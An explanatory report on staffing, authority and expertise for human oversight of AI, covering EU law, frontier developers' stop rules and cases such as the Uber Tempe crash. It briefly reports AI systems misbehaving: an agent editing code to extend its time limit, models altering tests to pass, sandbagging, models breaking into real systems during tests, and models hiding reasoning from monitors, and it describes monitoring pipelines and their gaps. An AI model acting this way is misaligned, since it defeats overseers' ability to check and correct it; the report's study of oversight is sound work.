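# Staffing, expertise and organisational culture in overseeing deployed AI systems

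## What overseeing an AI system involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist checking a brain scan on which software has marked a possible bleed, a caseworker reviewing a program's proposal to cut someone's benefits, and an engineer reading through code that an AI system wrote overnight. Aviation, nuclear power and factory control rooms had similar roles long before modern AI, and researchers have studied them for decades. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, now requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

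A person assigned to oversee an AI system may not have time to check its output, may not know what a failure looks like, or may need a manager's permission to act on one. These are mostly problems of staffing, training and organisation, so effective oversight depends heavily on how a hospital, a benefits office or an AI company is run.

### A working definition

Researchers and regulators used the term "human oversight" loosely for years. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims at "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system". One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. The framework grew out of a week that computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers spent discussing the term in the summer of 2025 at Schloss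 Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars.

*Deliberate* means that oversight is somebody's assigned job. The organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give the role a place in its structure, so a nurse who happens to notice an odd result is not overseeing the system in this sense. *Distributed* means that the work can be spread over several people and organisations. An operator might check single outputs while a specialist takes the borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over months, and a compliance officer checks whether the operators and developers are talking to each other.

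To *monitor* an AI system is to check it against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. An overseer can *intervene* by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, sending the system back for retraining, or escalating, which means passing the concern to someone with more authority or knowledge.

Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways of achieving this. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the person rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Overseers can also add risk if they keep overriding correct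 outputs.

### Using, testing and auditing

The framework separates a task layer, where people and an AI system do a job, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and act on what they see. Each layer has its own task, people and organisational rules. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. For example, a radiologist works in the task layer when she reads a scan with the help of a diagnostic tool, and in the oversight layer when she overrides the tool's finding and reports the error.

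Two duties given to the same person can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. The manager cannot do both if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

Many users are not overseers. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the Dagstuhl seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues do not count patients who talk to a mental health chatbot as overseers, and note that the AI Act does not oblige people to oversee systems they use privately. The distinction is blurry, though. When Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to automated insulin pumps, the main real-time overseer is the patient. The difference seems to be preparation, since the pump wearer gets training,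 alarms and the authority to switch the automation off.

The Dagstuhl definition concerns systems in use, so testing before release is a separate activity. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts that oversight can begin earlier but concentrates on live operation, when a person can still act before an output takes effect. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns against treating reviewers as a substitute for testing. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. By the EDPS's account, the program's providers relied on oncologists to catch bad recommendations, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

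Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw the boundary differently in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and use "oversight" for policy and governance work and for finding and remedying failures afterwards. Under their definitions, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) counts as oversight even before release, while approving each output live is closer to control. They are right that finding a problem prevents nothing unless someone can act on it. For staffing, however, the Dagstuhl boundary is more practical, because the same radiologist notices and corrects a wrong finding during the same shift, and she needs the time and authority to do both.

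An audit examines whether the whole arrangement works, usually after the fact and often from outside. The EDPS wants regular external audits of the overseers as well as the system. These would check how often operators simply go along with the system, whether they have enough time, and whether their employer encourages them to disagree. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect a good tool or inattentive officers. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how often the tool was wrong and what the officers did in those cases.

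Langer and colleagues also exclude training and interface design from their definition of oversight, classing both as things that make oversight possible. Under that definition, a training course does not by itself prove that an organisation oversees its systems.

### Three layers, one loop

Gaube and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI system usually requires at least three layers of oversight. *Real-time oversight* corrects individual outputs before they do harm. *Systemic oversight* reviews many cases together and changes the system or the way people work with it. *Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts. In each layer, overseers repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and check the effects of their intervention.

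In the worked example, an AI tool checks incoming head CTs, which are X-ray scans of the skull and brain. It highlights suspicious regions, gives a probability of bleeding and moves urgent cases up the queue. A missed bleed can delay referral to a neurosurgeon, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

The radiologist on duty is the real-time overseer. She monitors the tool by comparing its marks with the image, the patient's history and any earlier scans. If she disagrees with the tool, she assesses the consequences of acting on its finding or ignoring it, and how far she trusts her own judgement under that day's workload. If she decides to override it, she intervenes by changing the report it drafted, asking a colleague for a second opinion or calling the stroke team, and she records the discrepancy.

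That record matters because a single miss may be chance. Clinical safety officers, who belong to the systemic layer, review dashboards and incident reports weekly or monthly. They look for clusters, such as a jump in false alarms after a software update or repeated misses in one group of patients. They ask whether the model has drifted, meaning its performance has slipped as patients, scanners or protocols have changed. A radiology governance committee can make the decision at this level, and might limit the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions, tell the hospital's digital health team and report the fault to the vendor.

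In the compliance layer, hospital compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators compare the same evidence with the tool's approved uses and contractual terms, giving little weight to local clinical preference. They can order retraining, restrict the tool or withdraw its certification.

None of these people can do the others' work. The radiologist cannot retrain the model, and the safety officer never sees the patient whose scan the tool misread. If busy radiologists correct the tool's errors without logging them, the dashboard shows a system that is working well. Gaube and colleagues list the ways oversight can fail. The overseer may not receive the relevant information, may not notice it, or may misread it. Even if she reads it correctly, she may lack the authority or skill to act, or the available action may be too slow or too costly at that moment.

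Sterz and colleagues define oversight more narrowly. They do not count tracking system performance or making engineering decisions as oversight, though an overseer may also do these tasks. Their definition would leave out much of the systemic layer. The wider definition fits the CT case better, since drift cannot be seen from the reading room.

There is still little evidence for the framework. Gaube and colleagues tried it out by filling in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the exercise showed that two formally designated overseers could each assume the other was responsible. The template can therefore expose gaps on paper, but the exercise did not test whether hospitals that adopt it miss fewer bleeds.

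### What makes an overseer effective

Layers and loops describe how oversight is arranged. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions, all of which the person doing the overseeing must meet.

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does an office that ignores the overseer's objections by default.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
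- *Self-control*: the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep rules this out. So does a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the interests of everyone else involved.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Someone supervising a factory robot needs a way to stop it at once, while the supervisor of a tool that ranks university applicants may need only the power to disregard its ranking and report problems to the provider.

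Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An organisation can therefore make someone formally answerable for a system while withholding what she would need to be actually responsible for it. Madeleine Elish calls people in that position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

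The conditions also seem to affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. How much people felt they knew may differ from how much they did know. Still, the finding suggests that taking away an overseer's options can weaken other conditions as well as her causal power.

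How much of this can an individual manage alone? Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight: five in the system's design, six in the person and five in the working environment. Even the personal ones are only partly personal, since they include training, which employers usually provide, and exhaustion, which depends on working hours. Sorting the conditions by who can supply them gives roughly this picture:

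| Condition | What the overseer can bring | What depends on the employer or the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Skill in using the controls | Controls that work, permission to use them, time before the output takes effect |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the field, effort to stay informed | Information about the system's state and limits, training, time to review |
| Self-control | Conscientiousness, arriving rested | Bearable hours, a job that can hold a person's attention |
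| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm | Targets and incentives that do not punish caution, no conflicting second role |

Overseers depend on their organisation most clearly for causal power, because they cannot grant themselves the right to override the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories for different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change a job seeker's category. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

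Employers also shape overseers' intentions, though these seem the most private of the four. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff could in theory override the system. According to the EDPS, their performance targets rewarded the volume of notices over accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

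Self-control is the condition that a person comes closest to meeting on her own, at least for an afternoon. Over months, the design of the job matters more. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgment, such as working out where the AI tended to award points wrongly or making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. The study had only four workshops of three people each, and a 20-minute exercise cannot show how a year of such work affects people, but the results suggest that motivation depends on more than character.

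### From training to public use

Two organisations usually share the duty of supplying these conditions. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. In the CT example, the vendor is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The developer decides which controls and warnings exist, the deployer decides which staff work with them, and both have legal duties. Sometimes one company is both, as in internal deployment, where a developer's own staff use a model before or without its public release.

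What people oversee changes between training and deployment. During training, they judge or correct a model's outputs to shape its behaviour. Researchers use "scalable oversight" for the problem of doing this with limited human effort, or when the model may be better at the task than its supervisors. This is mainly a question of training methods and is distinct from overseeing systems in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of scalable oversight methods in production at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

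Once staff put a model to work inside the company, overseeing it means overseeing a stream of actions, often too many for anyone to read in full. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to, for example, the code and experiments that AI systems produce when they do AI research.

AI agents take a series of actions, such as running code or editing files, with little human direction. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a gap between the goal a user sets, the plan the agent makes and the steps it carries out. In 2024 Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments overran, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer who checked only the final result could have missed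 this. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory, conclude that overseers need to set constraints and permissions before a task, watch the agent during it, and reconstruct what happened afterwards.

Oversight at release concerns a product and its instructions, limits and controls. Once the product is in public use, oversight concerns many copies of it, in settings the developer may never have seen. A hospital can watch its own cases, and a developer can look for patterns across customers, but a person using a chatbot alone at home may have no assigned overseer. Langer and colleagues list this as an open problem, including the question of who is responsible for a smart toy that has no deployer. For AI used in psychotherapy, one working group at the seminar imagined a control room from which staff could follow conversations between patients and the AI and step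 in. Gaube and colleagues warn that such oversight can threaten the privacy of the patients it is meant to protect.

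## Oversight roles and the authority to intervene

To stop a failing AI system, an overseer needs three things that organisations often confuse. *Responsibility* means having to answer for what the system does. *Formal authority* is the right, under the organisation's rules, to order a change or a halt. *Practical power* is the ability to stop the system before it does harm, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

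People with formal authority to intervene do not always have the practical power to do so. The Polish employment advisers, for example, were allowed to override the algorithm but had little practical power to do it. An engineer with administrator access to a computing cluster may be in the opposite position. She could end a runaway job in seconds, but company rules may require her to ask someone first, and that person may be asleep if the problem occurs at night.

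Who can intervene also depends on what would be stopped. A junior employee can reject a single output with little disruption. Suspending a tool across a whole hospital interrupts many people's work, and withdrawing a frontier model can cost its developer a lot of money, so people further from the problem tend to make these decisions.

### Who can stop a model at a frontier developer

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on who makes decisions about dangerous models. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The framework covers incident response and legal responsibility, and refers to OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* for the details of who decides about deployment. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed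 it as current in early December.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| On-call responders | Safety, security and research teams, who should pause a training or test run if they cannot rule out a serious alert | Outside the policy's governance rules |
| Specialists who assess the risk | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation | In-house experts draft a Risk Report, and other staff criticise it |
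| Executives who decide | The CEO, or a person the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board level | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, and in one situation must approve it |

On-call responders have the least time to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a process for training and testing in which automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes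 that the alarm is false.

This is a good rule for people in a weak position, because a team that is still unsure after half an hour doesn't have to win an argument to stop the activity. But the rule has two gaps. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity, so up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything, and an AI agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI also doesn't say which of the three teams makes the final decision, so each could leave it to the others, like the two overseers in the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues worked through.

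OpenAI has a response plan for incidents more generally. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or journalists. Staff judge how severe the incident is and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then contain it and look for its root cause. The framework does not identify which role may take a released model offline.

Decisions about whether to release a model take longer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say on the group's decisions. The group can recommend against a release but cannot block it, and leadership can decide without waiting for the group.

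Under this arrangement, one identifiable person makes the decision and is accountable for it, and a deadlocked committee cannot delay an urgent safeguard. However, the people who know most about the risk cannot veto the decision, and they depend on the executives they advise for their seats. OpenAI has also reorganised the safety teams that produce evidence about such risks more than once.

Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The approval procedure doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of violations. These duties give one person a lot of authority, and she may have to judge complaints about decisions she approved. Anthropic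 partly addresses this by letting staff report violations to other people, including a board member when the complaint concerns the officer.

The boards of both companies mostly act after the executives. OpenAI's directors can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's executives share each approved Risk Report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must both approve a report in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. This requirement seems sensible, since a company under competitive pressure has an obvious reason to find that argument convincing.

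Risk Reports appear only every three to six months. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two reports, the next report will cover that decision after the fact. A board that learns of a problem this way can change the company's practice, but the company also needs someone who can halt a run immediately.

OpenAI's legal structure shows how responsibility for a model can be separated from practical power over it. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its most capable models in the EU, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk there. The framework does not explain how those directors would halt a model if the American parent company wanted to keep running it.

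### Who can stop a system at a deployer

Deployers have a similar chain, though fewer of them write it down. In a benefits office that buys software to flag suspicious claims, a caseworker can dismiss a flag in her own case. Her supervisor cannot change the software but sets the targets that determine whether dismissing a flag counts as careful work or as falling behind. The manager who runs the tool day to day can usually suspend it or narrow its use. Legal, data protection and risk staff can object, and the head of the office decides whether to keep the tool. US federal agencies also have chief AI officers, who coordinate AI use across the agency.

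In both the Polish case and Robodebt, pressure from managers or their targets did much to make front-line staff's right to override meaningless in practice. Supervisors are easy to leave off a map of oversight roles because they have no formal one.

A deployer can stop using a system but usually cannot repair it, because only the vendor can retrain the model or change its thresholds. The vendor may also be serving hundreds of other customers. The contract therefore matters, because it determines whether the vendor must respond within a day or a quarter, whether the deployer can see the logs, and whether the deployer can switch the tool off without paying a penalty.

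Stopping a system also requires another way to do its work. If the office has let go of the staff who checked claims by hand, suspending the software means nobody gets paid. The manager still has the authority to suspend it, but she will hesitate much longer before doing so. An organisation can lose its practical power to intervene in this way without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Three lines of defence

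Banks and other large companies have a standard way of dividing these roles, called the "three lines of defence". Operating teams manage the risks they take in their daily work. Risk and compliance functions set standards, advise the operating teams and challenge them. Internal audit checks whether both are doing their jobs and reports to the board, so that it doesn't depend on the managers whose work it examines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised the model in 2020 and now calls it the Three Lines Model.

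Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the three lines of defense model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams form the first line and are responsible for the risks of the models they build. Specialist functions for risk, compliance, safety or ethics form the second line, which supports and challenges the first. The third line is an internal audit team that reports its own assessment to the board. Schuett argues that this structure could expose risks that nobody covers, make risk management more effective and help the board supervise executives. If a board hears about safety only from the CEO, it can hardly tell whether the CEO's account is complete.

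OpenAI and Anthropic fit this model only in part. Their research teams correspond to the operating teams and their safety specialists to the risk functions, but internal audit has no clear equivalent. OpenAI describes continuing legal and compliance reviews. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. None of these is a permanent audit team that reports to the board, which Schuett argued for separately in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023).

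The model's record in banking is a reason for caution. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that banks had blurred the lines between these functions, and that staff who brought in revenue had more standing than those in risk, compliance and audit. Arndorfer and Minto, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2015, listed several recurring weaknesses: operating teams had incentives to take risks, risk functions often lacked independence and expertise, and internal audit's own assessments could be inadequate.

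These weaknesses carry over to AI companies. A safety team that needs computing time from the research division is not fully independent of it. Internal auditors are unlikely to know how to judge the quality of a test for deceptive behaviour, which few people do. Having three groups can make everyone feel safer while each relies on the others to catch the problem. There is little direct evidence that companies with three lines have fewer serious failures, partly because nearly every large bank has them, which leaves few banks without them for comparison.

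Outsiders could fill some gaps in a developer's own oversight. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and documents. The evaluators would continuously examine how the company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The paper also calls for clear escalation mechanisms, which an evaluator would need in order to report a failed monitoring system the same day.

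### What EU law asks for

The AI Act divides the duty of oversight between developer and deployer. Article 14 concerns the developer, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the design must let an overseer

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
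- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

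Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This goes further than a duty to raise staff's general AI literacy, because it applies to the specific people who do the overseeing. Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

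The two articles match the difference between power and authority fairly well, since they require the developer to supply a working stop button and the deployer to supply a person who is allowed to press it. But the Act does not define "authority", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A deployer might satisfy the wording with a sentence in a job description, even if everyone in the office knows that pressing the button would end their career. Regulators and courts will have to decide how closely to examine whether staff can use their authority in practice.

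The EU AI Act's human oversight duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, it moved the date to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, a hospital or benefits office therefore has no obligation under Article 26(2), though other laws may already require some form of human review. General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the Act, so these duties do not directly govern how a developer supervises a model inside its own laboratories.

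### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" applies to people who have responsibility but little authority or power. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the panel's designers had shaped what the operators could know. Elish finds a similar pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots, who had little practice flying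 by hand at that altitude, had to take over in a confusing situation.

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

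According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept changing its classification of her, and with each change it lost track of where she was heading. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving.

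The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The NTSB also found that Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its operators ineffectively, and had no adequate means of countering the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but the company rarely reviewed the footage. The board also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of the testing.

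In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but the operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea explains that outcome better than it explains the crash. The operator had a brake pedal, a clear duty to watch the road and, by the NTSB's account, enough time to react, so calling her a mere crumple zone would excuse too much. But Uber decided that she would do a monotonous job alone at night, with little chance that anyone would notice if her attention lapsed. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she had causal power, while the company had made self-control harder to sustain. An account of the crash should include both her failure and Uber's poor design of the job.

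### Fictional oversight and how to test for it

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer formally supervises an AI system but cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or a reason to object, yet the organisation's records still show that a human reviewed every case. Unlike the moral crumple zone, which concerns who takes the blame after a failure, fictional oversight can go on for years without an accident to reveal it.

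They want organisations to replace the claim that a human is "in the loop" with tests of what the reviewer can do. An organisation would have to

- set a minimum amount of review time for safety-critical decisions;
- give reviewers the primary evidence and information about where the model's output came from;
- define routes for overriding and escalating, and measure their use;
- name someone responsible for the safety of the deployed system from end to end;
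- fix in advance the failures that will stop a release or trigger a return to an earlier version.

They also suggest indicators of whether review is real, such as the average time per case, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many planted errors they catch. Planted errors look the most useful. A low override rate is ambiguous, as the VioGén audit showed, but catching only four of 50 planted errors would be much clearer evidence that review is not working.

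The article is a perspective piece with no new data, so it cannot show how common fictional oversight is or whether these tests reduce harm. Some of the tests could also backfire. Naming a responsible person helps only if that person can change the budget, the staffing and the release date. Otherwise, the organisation has only decided in advance who will take the blame. Uber had a named person in the driver's seat, but according to the NTSB, its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager responsible for assessing and reducing risk.

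Preset stop criteria, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, seem more promising because people choose them before they know how much they would lose by stopping. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Staff would then have to justify continuing a run, which would reverse the usual practice of requiring someone to justify stopping it.

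Anthropic has moved partly in the other direction. Its first policy, in 2023, included a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Applying this policy takes more judgment than applying the 30-minute rule, which an engineer can do with a clock. Executives must judge whether a competitor is about to catch up, and they have a large stake in the answer.

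## The expertise overseers need at each stage

An overseer with the authority to stop an AI system still has to recognise when to do so. Sterz and colleagues call this condition epistemic access. In practice it draws on four kinds of knowledge, which a single training course is unlikely to cover, and very few people have all four.

### Four kinds of knowledge

*Domain knowledge* is knowledge of the work itself, such as medicine, law or benefits rules. A radiologist uses it to see that a bright spot on a head CT is harmless calcium, not fresh blood. The EDPS notes that operators who feel unqualified in a specialised field may defer to the system's apparent expertise.

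*Knowledge of how AI models fail* covers mistakes that a competent colleague would rarely make. A language model can invent a court case and describe it in polished legal prose, agree with a user's false belief, or pass a software test by altering the test. An experienced lawyer may miss the invented case because the people she has known who write that well don't make up precedents.

*Knowledge of the particular system* includes its permitted uses, its weaknesses and what the last update changed. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Pilots of the model knew how to fly, but many knew little about MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without their input. The EDPS attributes their difficulty in overriding it partly to poor training and limited transparency.

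*Safety engineering and security* is knowledge of how a system of people, software and controls can fail, and how to contain the damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, learned its importance in July 2026. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access, and the model took action against real people outside the exercise. AISI already employed specialists in how models fail, but the fixes it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) were largely security work: tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

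### How the mix changes from development to public use

Gaube and colleagues describe a division of work in which developers monitor performance and domain experts judge outputs. That division suits a hospital tool, but for a general-purpose model the jobs change more from stage to stage, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Oversight tasks and related work | Typical jobs | Knowledge most in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
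| Development | Test for dangerous abilities and deception, read transcripts, contain the tests | Evaluation researcher, interpretability researcher, security engineer | How models fail; security |
| Internal deployment | Answer alerts, review AI-written code, limit agents' access | On-call responder, security engineer, senior programmer | The particular system; security |
| Release | Judge answers in specialist fields, attack the safeguards, write limits and instructions | Physician, biologist, red-teamer, product manager | Domain; how models fail |
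| Public use | Check outputs, look for patterns of harm, act on complaints | Radiologist, caseworker, clinical safety officer, abuse investigator | Domain; the particular system |

During internal deployment, as in training, automated monitors do most of the initial review. OpenAI places its human responders after four automated layers, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), so they get the cases that those layers flagged as serious or could not resolve. Suppose an agent has copied a file of passwords. A responder has to work out whether the agent followed a careless instruction or exceeded its permissions, which requires knowing the company's servers and access rules. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also lists a review before internal use and checks on proposed code changes. A programmer can check those changes well only if she knows the surrounding code.

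Knowledge of a company's own set-up can matter more than insight into the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. It first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests that it believed might have had internet access. The search missed a fourth incident because Anthropic had overlooked other tests that also had access, a gap in its knowledge of its own computer set-up. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious.

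At release, overseers need a wider range of domain experts, because a general-purpose model may answer questions about medicine, tax and chemistry. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well models answer health questions, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the criteria for grading 5,000 conversations. Physicians know what a good answer contains, but red-teamers are more likely to foresee how a determined user could coax the model into a dangerous one.

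After release, much of the work of oversight passes to people who did not help build the system. A hospital's radiologists have the domain knowledge, but they depend on the vendor to tell them which patients were missing from the training data and what changed in the latest version.

### Reading a frontier model's reasoning

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Evaluators read these *reasoning traces*, also called chains of thought, for signs of what a model is trying to do. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, comes from reading these traces.

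The traces are becoming a weaker source of evidence. *Monitorability* is the extent to which monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

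*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes AISI's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave topics out without being instructed to. Even so, evaluators can no longer assume that a model did not compute something because it is missing from the written reasoning.

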